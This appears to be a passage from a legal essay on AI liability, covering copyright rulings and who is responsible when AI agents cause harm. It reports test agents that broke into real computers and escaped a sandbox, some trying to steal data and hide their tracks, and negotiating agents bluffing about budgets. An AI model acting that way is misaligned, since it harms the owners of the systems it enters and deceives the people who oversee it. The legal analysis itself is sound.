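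Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days later in *Kadrey v. Meta*, mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of market harm. Here too, the authors had little reason to object to the model's outputs. Meta had trained its model, Llama, not to repeat its sources, and experts could not get it to produce more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books.

But Chhabria also thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases, because a model can flood the market with works that compete with the originals without copying their words. Filters don't prevent this competition. A romance novelist may lose her readers to ten thousand generated romances even if none contains a sentence of hers. Ayres and Balkin recognise the problem when they discuss licensing, and say that infringement matters because it weakens the incentive to create. Yet the steps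 they list deal only with copies and close imitations. They leave open whether governments should support human artists in some way other than copyright.

State of mind mattered more in the part of the Anthropic case about pirated books. The company had downloaded millions of them for a central library, and Alsup held that fair use did not excuse this. He planned a trial on damages, including whether the infringement was wilful, but Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement was approved in July 2026.

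The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, four times the statutory minimum. The maximum for wilful infringement would have been around $75 billion in total. No court decided whether Anthropic had acted wilfully, though the possibility must have influenced the negotiations. A jury deciding that question would have had to consider what the people who downloaded the books knew, and Claude's lack of intentions would have been irrelevant.

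### ROSS

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training was stricter. A startup called ROSS Intelligence had built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. It trained the system on about 25,000 memos from a contractor, which based many of the memos' questions on headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Thomson Reuters write for the legal database Westlaw. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that ROSS had wanted to be a direct competitor and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose".

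ROSS's product filtered its output so that it returned only passages from public court opinions, and users never saw a headnote. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the trial judge had counted this in the company's favour when he considered how much it had taken, although he ruled against it overall. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, reports that the appeals court thought ROSS had taken more than it needed, since it could have written its questions from ten million free opinions. The headnotes were easier to use, but the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

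ROSS might well have qualified for the safe harbour if the only test were how well a company keeps copies away from users. To reach the Third Circuit's result, Ayres and Balkin would need to add a step about choosing training material. They could easily do so, since they offer their list of steps only as examples and already ask for care in choosing training data to prevent defamation.

The court considered what ROSS was trying to do, but relied largely on outward evidence. ROSS had advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched. The court paid much less attention to whether ROSS had behaved honestly. Brinsa describes a footnote about employees who concealed their purpose when they sought access to Westlaw. In that footnote, the court said that good faith, to whatever extent it still matters in fair use, counted against the company.

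The ruling does not settle the question for chatbots, because ROSS's system generated no new text. That question is now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, in the combined lawsuits by authors and newspapers against OpenAI and Microsoft. Hendrix (*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide it without a trial, and that he has since accepted 56 briefs from outside groups.

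### Cox v. Sony

The Supreme Court has moved away from objective standards for contributory infringement. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because it knew that some subscribers were downloading songs illegally and kept serving them. In 2019, a jury found that Cox had acted wilfully and awarded $1 billion for more than 10,000 works, almost $100,000 each, according to Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. An appeals court threw out the award but kept the finding of contributory infringement.

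The Supreme Court reversed that finding 9–0 on 25 March 2026. Under the new test, as Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains, a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. The copyright owner must show either that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to infringement. Knowing about the infringement is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but would have kept other routes to liability open, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026).

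Cox banned infringement in its contracts, sent warnings, and suspended or closed some accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. These precautions made it harder to argue that Cox was encouraging piracy, but the Court did not require them. It held that merely failing to cut off infringing customers does not make a provider liable. Ayres and Balkin would make an AI company liable for carelessness wherever the law requires intention from a human being, so the Court's position on this point is now further from theirs than when they wrote.

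Still, a court can apply the test by looking at outward conduct. A company that advertised its chatbot as a way to get bestsellers for free would be inducing infringement, whatever its managers privately thought. Contract law judges intention in a fairly similar way.

How far *Cox* protects AI companies depends on who makes the copy. If a user asks for a Taylor Swift song and the model supplies it, a court might treat the user as the infringer and the company as a helper, which would be liable only if it had the required intention. If the court instead decided that the company made the copy, intention would not matter. A company would have a strong reason to install filters in return for the safe harbour's protection if it otherwise faced $30,000 a novel, but much less reason if *Cox* already protected it.

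## When an AI agent does harm that nobody ordered

Defamation and copyright concern what a program writes, but an AI agent can also do damage by acting. In the summer of 2026, models from several companies broke into real organisations' computers while their developers were testing them. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between July and September. Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

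The best-known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 葉 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese news article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of a test environment and tried to steal data and hide what they had done. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley mentioned other recent attacks, including some on US government departments and the Australian government.

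Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that the reports on the incident would read something like an indictment with a confession attached if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". But Johnson (2026) points out in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that nobody at these companies had asked the agents to hack anyone.

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Justice Department tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. The engineers running a test did not know that their agents were inside somebody else's system, and a prosecutor cannot charge a program. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not look to this law, as it stands, for a charge.

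Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, disagrees. He thinks the first company this happened to could say it didn't know its agents were capable of it, but no company can say so after a second, third or fourth incident. His conclusion seems hasty. A bus company knows that some of its drivers will have accidents next year, but it doesn't knowingly cause any of them. A company that knows agents sometimes break into computers is similarly aware of a risk, which is closer to recklessness than to knowledge.

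In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The victim of a break-in might still sue the company for negligence, but would lose if it had taken reasonable care. Even a careless company might escape liability if the victim's only loss was the money spent investigating the break-in, since American courts limit negligence claims for purely economic losses.

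### Carelessness as a crime

Ayres and Balkin never work out a criminal case. If their rule applied to the hacking law, prosecutors would have to prove that the people who designed, maintained or used the agent had been careless, rather than that anyone knew of the break-in. An engineer who connected a test to the internet by mistake could then be guilty of hacking.

Ayres and Balkin's argument that a program has no liberty to protect is weakest when the penalty is prison, because the engineer would serve the sentence. It works better when the penalty is a fine on the company.

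Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 article on AI and legal intent, suggest a middle course. They would ask whether the people who decided to deploy an agent were reckless in doing so. Developers who release a powerful agent into finance or healthcare without adequate safeguards could be reckless even if nobody foresaw the particular harm. Courts can also treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it, so a company that could have tested its agent under stress and chose not to might be held responsible.

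They also suggest that legislatures could make it an offence to deploy an inadequately controlled system in a high-risk setting, even if it harms nobody, much as dangerous driving is a crime even if the driver hits nobody. Still, they regard criminal law as the least promising way to deal with harm by AI, and worry that stretching the idea of a guilty mind too far would discredit it. Their recklessness test depends on a real person's awareness, which makes it easier to defend than a rule that requires only carelessness. The test would not fix the hacking law by itself, because that law requires more than recklessness about the access.

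### Judging the agent or the company

Ayres and Balkin treat holding an AI agent to an objective standard as the same thing as holding the people behind it to one. But an agent can behave badly even when the company behind it was careful, and that distinction becomes important in civil cases.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run the heating in blocks of flats. Ten times a year, the agent turns the heating off during a frost and a pipe bursts, each time causing $20,000 of flood damage to a shop downstairs. Better sensors would cost the company $60,000 a year and prevent four of the floods. Paying staff to watch the agent overnight would cost another $150,000 a year and prevent five more.

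Under a negligence rule, a court would compare the cost of each precaution with the damage it prevents. The sensors prevent $80,000 of damage for $60,000, so a reasonable company would install them. The night staff would prevent only $100,000 of damage for $150,000, so the company doesn't have to hire them. The shopkeepers bear the full $120,000 of damage from the six floods a year that remain.

Under strict liability, the company would pay that $120,000. Vicarious liability, the rule that makes a pizza shop pay for its driver's accident, falls in between because an employer pays only for an employee's wrongs. Suppose that in four of the six floods, the agent ignored a frost warning that any careful caretaker would have acted on. In the other two, a faulty sensor showed that the building was warm, which would have misled a careful caretaker too. Under vicarious liability, the company would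 pay only for the first four floods, or $80,000.

| Rule | Company's yearly cost (sensors plus damages) | Left with the shopkeepers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Vicarious liability | $140,000 | $40,000 |
| Strict liability | $180,000 | $0 |

The company would not hire the night staff under any of these rules, because paying for the floods is cheaper. This is a good argument for negligence, which produces the same precautions as strict liability here without making the company insure accidents it could not sensibly have prevented. The shopkeepers may well have insurance already.

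The rules do affect whether the company uses the agent at all. Suppose the agent saves it $150,000 a year compared with human caretakers, who cause no floods. Under negligence, the company gains $90,000 a year and uses the agent, even though sensors and floods together cost $180,000. Under strict liability, it would lose $30,000 a year and would keep the caretakers. Ayres and Balkin want AI companies to "internalize the costs of the risks they impose on society". A negligence rule does not achieve that, because the company can ignore $120,000 of the cost.

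To prove negligence, the victim also has to identify the missing safeguard. A shopkeeper would have to show that better sensors existed and what they cost, but the company holds most of the evidence. Mark Walters lost to OpenAI partly because he had no such evidence.

Ayres and Balkin don't choose between these rules. They cite *respondeat superior*, under which the company would pay for the four ignored warnings, but also propose duties of reasonable care, under which it would pay nothing. The first rule fits better with their principle that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by replacing a human with a machine. If a human caretaker had carelessly ignored the frost warnings, the company would have owed $80,000, however well it had trained him. If it owed nothing because the caretaker was a program, it would get the kind of reduction that the principle is meant to prevent.

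Vicarious liability has difficulties too. An employer generally isn't liable for what an employee does outside the job, and an AI company could argue that breaking into a stranger's computer was no part of its agent's work. But companies often give agents very broad instructions, and Gervais and Nay suggest, fairly persuasively, that the job could include everything the agent does to carry them out. An agent that breaks into a system to finish its assigned task would then still be doing its job.

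The law is similarly unclear about when an AI agent can bind its user to a contract. A Senate bill, S. 5051, would let people appoint AI agents to shop and manage accounts for them online, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not address this.

### Whether a program can intend anything

For the heating agent, a court only has to decide whether a careful caretaker would have acted differently. Hacking and fraud are harder because they require a state of mind, and a program without one has committed no wrong for its principal to be liable for. Ayres and Balkin's premise that today's programs lack intentions therefore matters a good deal in these cases, and several scholars reject it.

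In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors treat intention as a functional property, which depends on what a system does and how its goals guide its behaviour, not on whether it has an inner life. They propose ways to infer intention, and they would also place legal duties on AI agents themselves, which Ayres and Balkin do not consider. Such duties could simplify vicarious liability, since a court could find that the agent had broken one and then make the principal pay.

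Gervais and Nay accuse Ayres and Balkin of "metaphysical denial", the view that programs have no minds and so cannot have intentions, which means responsibility must always go back to a human. Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law has always involved more than a person's inner life. Judges infer it from conduct, and they convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing to them what their employees knew. So the useful question is when a court should treat a program's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose.

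The accusation is somewhat unfair. Ayres and Balkin also propose ascribing intentions to programs, and Gervais and Nay cite them for this in a footnote. Gervais and Nay reject legal personhood for AI and attribute its conduct to the humans and companies behind it. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), likewise oppose personhood and hold humans responsible for what their agents do.

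Gervais and Nay support their view with two experiments. In the first, they told an AI agent to build a small web service with a login system and then sabotaged its work. Necessary software was missing, files were locked, and settings became corrupted halfway through. They ran fifty trials, varying the order and severity of the failures.

The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal. It almost never just repeated a failed command, and it often referred to its earlier failures when it changed plan. Oddly, it finished most often in the hardest condition, with every type of failure active at once. Gervais and Nay think this is because small fixes could not work there, so the agent abandoned its tools and started again another way, for example in a different programming language.

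In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. One was told to keep the cost down and get access to the source code, and the other was told to earn as much as possible and protect its intellectual property. Every negotiation ended in a deal, usually in fewer than half the permitted rounds. The agents came up with contract terms nobody had given them. They also bluffed, claiming budget limits that weren't in their instructions.

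Courts do treat persistence as evidence of purpose. A man who tries a locked door, then the window, then the skylight probably means to get in. But the fifty trials show only that an agent keeps pursuing a goal that someone gave it. Liability under the hacking law depends on whether the defendant knew that the access was unauthorised, and neither experiment tested for that kind of knowledge. Gervais and Nay acknowledge that the experiments took place in controlled settings and don't represent all AI systems. They add that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, designed the experiments, ran them and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human steering. They present this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason for someone else to repeat the work.

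The bluffing is stronger evidence of intent. A human buyer who tells a seller that he cannot go above $50,000, knowing he has no such limit, has said something false on purpose. An agent that makes the same claim when its instructions contain no limit is in much the same position, at least from the outside. The 2026 break-ins provide similar evidence, because OpenAI's agents reportedly tried to cover their tracks, and prosecutors often argue that people who do so know they are doing wrong.

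Ayres and Balkin do not reply to these critics, but they would probably point out that they say only that current programs do not have intentions "in the way that humans do", which leaves room for intentions of some other kind. Their rule also doesn't really depend on this premise, because it requires only that there are humans behind the program whom a court can hold to a standard of care.

That answer protects the rule but weakens the case for adopting it. If courts can infer an agent's intention from its behaviour, they could leave the fraud and hacking rules as they are, find the required state of mind in the agent, and hold the company liable as its principal. The company would then be liable even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Under Ayres and Balkin's rule, it would be liable only if it had been careless. Denying that programs have intentions can therefore lead to more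 lenient treatment of AI companies.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) challenges even the fallback, arguing that holding humans liable will sometimes be insufficient. Someone might set up an agent anonymously and disappear, or a small company might run an agent that causes more damage than the company could pay for. A standard of reasonable care doesn't help the victim if there is nobody to sue or no money to collect. These cases don't show that the rule is wrong when a solvent company is behind the agent, as in all the break-ins that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed.

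### Three answers from legislators

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in defence that the AI did so autonomously. Balkin had predicted this excuse in 2015. The law still allows other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability, and it doesn't specify how much care a company must take. The heating company could not argue that its agent acted autonomously, but it could still show that it had installed the right sensors, in which case the shopkeepers would still bear their $120,000 loss under a negligence rule.

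The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. This assumes that existing law makes them liable, which Weil doubts. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley, a Republican, as at odds with the White House and much of his party because he wants new regulation.

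Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that it would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents. According to 葉, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and let the US and state attorneys general enforce it. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. An operator would be liable only if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss.

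The bill's test for developers is very close to what Ayres and Balkin propose. A developer's liability would depend on whether it took reasonable care, rather than on whether it knew of the break-in. Unlike their essay, the bill applies that standard to an actual crime. Murphy has said that executives might go to prison, so the objection about the careless engineer is no longer hypothetical. Operators would still be judged by a subjective standard, which Ayres and Balkin would not give them. Treating the two groups differently makes some sense, because a developer can test a model for hacking ability far more easily than a business that rents it. But a business that gives an agent too much freedom without thinking about it could escape liability under this bill, even if only that business could have prevented the harm.

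Bailey also said that hacking laws are supposed to be technology neutral, and he is not sure that amending this one for AI agents would help. Other people Johnson interviewed would rather rely on the Federal Trade Commission, which could treat an agent's break-in as an unfair or deceptive trade practice and fine the developer.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would go further than Hawley and Murphy. On 7 October she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc explains that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which amounts to strict liability.

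This would get the shopkeepers their $120,000, but from the company that built the agent, not the one that put it in charge of the heating. That could work well if the developer is better able to make the agent safe, but it works less well for precautions only the heating company can take, such as installing sensors in its own buildings. A developer that had to pay for every flood would presumably charge the heating company more, or refuse to supply the agent until the sensors were installed.
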